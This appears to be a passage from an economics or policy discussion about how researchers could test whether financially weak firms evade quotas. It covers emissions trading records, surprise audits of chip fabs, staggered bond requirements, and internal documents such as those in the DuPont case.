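Researchers could start by matching violations of existing quotas with companies' accounts. The EU's emissions trading system records how much each plant emitted and how many allowances it handed in. Researchers could check whether plants miss their obligations more often as their owners approach bankruptcy, and whether this pattern disappears among very large companies. They would have to separate companies that chose not to comply from those that had run out of cash.

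To detect hidden production, which those records wouldn't reveal, a quota authority would need surprise audits of randomly chosen fabs, packaging plants and traders. It would also need figures on each company's debts, cash and payouts to shareholders at the time. If financially weaker companies had more unexplained wafers under the same inspection rules, that would be direct evidence of the judgment-proof problem.

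A bond requirement could also provide a test if it took effect at different times for different companies, as it did in Texas, and if the order were random or at least outside the companies' control. This would work for hundreds of chip traders, but there are too few leading manufacturers for a statistical comparison. For companies like TSMC and Samsung, the best evidence would probably be internal documents like those in the DuPont case, if those documents recorded how much executives thought a violation would earn, how likely they thought they were to get caught and how much they expected to pay.
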